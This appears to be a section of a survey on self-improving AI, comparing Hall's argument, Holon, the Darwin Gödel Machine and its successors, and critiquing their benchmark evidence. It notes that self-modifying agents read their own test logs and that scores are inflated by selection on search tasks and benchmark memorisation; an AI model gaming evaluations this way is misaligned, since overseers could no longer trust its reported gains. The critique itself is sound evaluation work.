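A machine needs only a small instruction table to be universal, and a more complicated table doesn't let it compute anything new. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether learning has a similar threshold, above which a program can improve itself without limit. He distinguishes this from the ability to build an equal. If a person could build a human-level AI, and that AI could build another, this would not show that either could improve indefinitely. A faster processor doesn't count as self-improvement either, because it only does the same things sooner.

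His case against a threshold starts from experience. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Early programs that extended their own knowledge, such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, worked for a while and then stopped making progress. Any learner that works quickly must also favour some hypotheses over others, which limits what it can learn. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler that, applied to its own code, might become 20 per cent faster, then another 3 per cent, and soon stop improving.

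Hall nevertheless concludes that unlimited improvement is possible, and he finds the scientific community the most convincing example. Individuals get stuck in their assumptions and die, but a community can try many assumptions and keep those that work. He argues that if people can build one human-level AI, they can build a community of them.

This argument assumes that science has no upper limit, which a few centuries of progress can't establish. Science also receives new observations all the time, so it is weak evidence about a closed system. "Without limit" also needs a specified measure. By Gold's theorem, no computable learner, however powerful, can identify every computable function, although an endless series of ever better learners is possible. Hall makes a compatible point about Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no program can carry out exactly. Programs can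 approximate it ever more closely, with no fixed stopping point.

Hall also expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". The agents that now rewrite their own code are evidence against at least the "not programmers" part of that forecast.

### Holon and AERA

*The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) describes an architecture from the self-programming tradition. The aim is "work on command". For example, a factory system told to stop assembling one product and start on another, with different tools and new safety limits, should respond at once without retraining.

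Holon learns a language for describing its world and an interpreter that uses descriptions in this language to predict and control what happens. When a prediction fails, Holon uses the difference between the predicted and actual states to repair the interpreter. If a robot arm wrongly predicts that it can lift a part, an ordinary learner might adjust a parameter. Holon also models its own capabilities, such as battery life and lifting capacity, so its repair could add a new relation between them. It can add or remove dimensions of its state at any time, and it reasons about the likely effects of an action before taking it.

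Its predecessor AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, follows the same approach. In Yampolskiy's summary of this line of work, the parts of such a system can create one another, and the system can analyse and rewrite its own structure. Its autonomy is bounded if some parts cannot be rewritten. Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson argue that such a system must test its changes by experiment because proofs of correctness are intractable.

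Holon's changeable part can grow and the system can use what it adds, so in a model with unlimited memory it may compute more than a finite automaton can. But Steunebrink and colleagues give no limit on which hypotheses Holon can reach, so they give no bound on the data it needs. They also report no test scores. They contrast Holon with a trained network that only multiplies its input by fixed weights. DeltaNet and similar models already change their memory during use, so a fair test would compare Holon with one of those too.

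### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replace the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts from one coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection and existing children lower it, but every agent keeps some chance.
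2. Let the parent study the logs of its own tests, propose a new feature and add it to a copy of its code.
3. Test the new agent on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more, and give the most promising agents further tasks.
4. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The archive keeps low-scoring agents because they may lead to better ones. Two agents in the best agent's lineage scored lower than their parents. The changes that survived included more precise editing tools, several attempts at each task, and a model that picks the best attempt.

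The main test was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must solve problems in existing Python projects. In results published in May 2025, the score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent after the system created 80 new agents, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). One run took about two weeks and incurred what Zhang and colleagues call "significant API costs". On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

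In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing those that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these, or about one in six of the whole set, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, in *SWE-bench Verified*, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. The DGM's first and last agents used the same language model, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the gain, but better tools could have helped the model reproduce solutions it had already seen.

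### What the DGM's ablations compare

Zhang and colleagues ran two ablations, each removing one part of the DGM to measure that part's contribution. In the first, the original agent wrote every modification, so improved agents never modified code. Scores rose early, but the gains soon tapered off. The second had no archive, and each change built on the latest working version, so a bad change made later progress harder. The full DGM scored higher than both versions on both benchmarks.

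The first ablation comes closest to switching self-modification off, but it still searches through agent programs by having a fixed agent rewrite other agents. The difference in performance between this ablation and the full DGM measures the benefit of letting improved agents do the rewriting. It doesn't measure the benefit of rewriting code in general, since the fixed agent's rewrites also led to progress.

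### The Huxley-Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

The DGM relies on the assumption that agents with higher coding scores are better at improving themselves. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's coding score often doesn't match its ability to improve itself. They therefore rate an agent by its clade metaproductivity, which combines the test results of its descendants. In biology, a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants.

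*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a system that selects agents by Thompson sampling. The system forms a probability distribution over each clade's success rate, draws a random number from each distribution and picks the clade with the highest number. Suppose agent P solves half its tasks but its clade has succeeded in 20 of 60 tests, while agent Q solves 40 per cent of its tasks and its clade has succeeded in 33 of 60 tests. Choosing by the agents' own scores would favour P. If Thompson sampling starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, it would pick Q about 99 times in 100. If the clades had instead succeeded in 2 and 3 of 6 tests, it would pick Q about 70 times in 100, because it explores more when evidence is scarce.

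According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true clade metaproductivity could simulate the Gödel machine. In practice the system can only estimate this value from the descendants tested so far, so the theorem doesn't show that its actual choices are optimal.

*Hyperagents* (2026) builds on the DGM by also letting agents edit the procedures for proposing and applying improvements. In the DGM, a handcrafted procedure generates the instructions for each self-modification, and the agents can't change it. Making these procedures editable also extends the method beyond coding, to domains where skill at the task may have little to do with skill at writing better agents. The change moves the system towards the third level of self-programming, where it changes its own principles of change. It doesn't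 enlarge the class of computable functions, because the theorem in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* already allows for changes to the improver.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) collects the scores that several such systems reported on parts of SWE-bench Verified:

| System | Starting score | Final score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) | 17% | 53% | A random subset |
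| DGM (2025) | 20.0% | 50.0% | A subset tested in stages |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) | Not listed | 56.7% | 60 tasks |
| A system by Liu and colleagues (2026) | Not listed | 78.3% | 60 tasks |

These scores can't be used to rank the methods, because the systems used different language models and tasks. Also, in a test of 60 tasks, chance alone typically moves a score near 50 per cent by 6 or 7 points, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the DGM is no larger than that.

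### What stays fixed in each proposal

| System | Fixed part | Changeable part | Rule for accepting a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Hardware | All software, including axioms and utility | Proof that switching beats continuing |
| Holon | The basic repair mechanism | The learned language, its interpreter and the world model | A failed prediction triggers a repair |
| DGM | Model weights, benchmark, archive and selection rules | The agent's Python code | The agent runs and can still edit code |
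| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Model weights, benchmark and clade-based selection | The agent's code | Clade results determine which agents to develop further |
| Hyperagents | Model weights, and the tasks that supply the scores | The agent's code and its improvement procedure | Test results and an archive, as in the DGM |

Some newer systems make more of their parts changeable. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine as changing its coding agent together with a second agent that reviews the code. The full benchmark still provides an outside check.

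The DGM's rule is much looser than the two-gate rule, which would require a clear improvement on separate validation tasks and a cap on the set of possible programs. The DGM can therefore explore more freely, but it has no guarantee about performance on new tasks.

### The three designs on every yardstick

The next table compares a conventionally trained network with the Gödel machine and the DGM. The network has a fixed size and precision, and its weights do not change after training. The other two have unlimited memory, which favours them. With limited memory, all three would be finite automata. The DGM's language model and archive count as part of the system, and its test results and random choices count as inputs.

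| Yardstick | Trained network | Gödel machine | DGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions computed | Proved: no more than a finite automaton | Proved: computable functions only | Proved: computable functions only |
| Time | Proved: a fixed number of steps per answer; finding the best weights is NP-hard | Proved: a switch beats waiting, if the axioms are true. Unknown: time to the first switch | Measured: about two weeks for 80 new agents. Unknown: how this grows with harder tasks |
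| Information gained | Proved: at most the number of bits in its weights | Proved: about log t bits, plus the information in its inputs | Proved: about log t bits, plus the information in its inputs |
| Learnable with unlimited data | Proved: only functions that its weights can represent | Proved: not all computable functions | Proved: not all computable functions, if a program generates its random choices |
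| Data needed | Proved: a finite number of examples, often far above what practice requires | Unknown: depends on the axioms and utility | Unknown: no cap on the agent's code. Measured: gains on a second benchmark |

Every "proved" entry for the DGM is a limit on what it can do. The evidence that it improves comes from measurements with particular models, tasks and budgets. The Gödel machine has a theorem about the quality of a switch, but no measurement of whether a switch would ever occur. Ranking the three by counting favourable cells would therefore be a mistake.

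### Judging a claim of greater power

A fair comparison gives both systems equal resources. Some of the DGM's improvements make an agent attempt each task several times, which uses more of the language model's time, so the original agent should get the same number of attempts. Suppose the original agent had an independent 20 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt, and a perfect judge picked the best of three attempts. It would solve 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8 per cent of tasks, almost as many as the DGM's best agent, without any change to how it makes each attempt. The gain would be smaller in practice because real tasks vary in difficulty and real judges make mistakes.

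A self-modifying architecture should also be compared with a strong alternative. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* tests learners that identify an unknown rule by asking a teacher 12 questions. After the distribution of inputs changed, a learner that revised its own method of choosing questions could be certain of the answers to 49.7 per cent of inputs, averaged over the stages before it finished, compared with 9.4 per cent for a frozen learner. A simple greedy rule, which chose each question by looking at a current sample of inputs, did better than both and needed fewer resources than the self-revising method. Comparing only the first two would have made self-revision look like the best approach.

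Both systems in a comparison need the same boundary. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the DGM's language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent's score rose from 50.0 to 59.5 per cent with no further self-modification. The original agent scored 19.0 per cent with the new model. Code and model both affect the score, so one can't attribute a gain to self-modification if both have changed. The boundary also affects whether the DGM counts as self-modifying. An individual agent rewrites its own code, but the DGM as a whole is a fixed search procedure that stores programs as data.

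The total should include the work done during the search. Testing 80 agents on up to 60 tasks each takes up to 4,800 attempts, not counting extra tests for the strongest agents or writing new code. The search could use nearly five times as many attempts as the tasks themselves for someone with only 1,000 tasks to complete, but it would add little to the total for someone with a million.

Finally, the test tasks must be kept out of the search. Choosing the best of many noisy scores tends to favour lucky agents, and the DGM's agents also read the logs of their own tests. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search but 30.7 on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored 14.0 and 14.2. The gain therefore shrank from 24 points to 16.5, and it may still be inflated because the full benchmark includes the search tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a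 Budget* describes AIDE², which reduces this problem by keeping a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

Zhang and colleagues also tested each evolved agent on the other benchmark, which had played no part in its development. The agent developed on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2 and close to the 30.7 of the agent developed on Polyglot. The agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, only slightly above the original agent's 20.0. If both of these scores come from 200 tasks, the difference is nine tasks, which could easily be due to chance.
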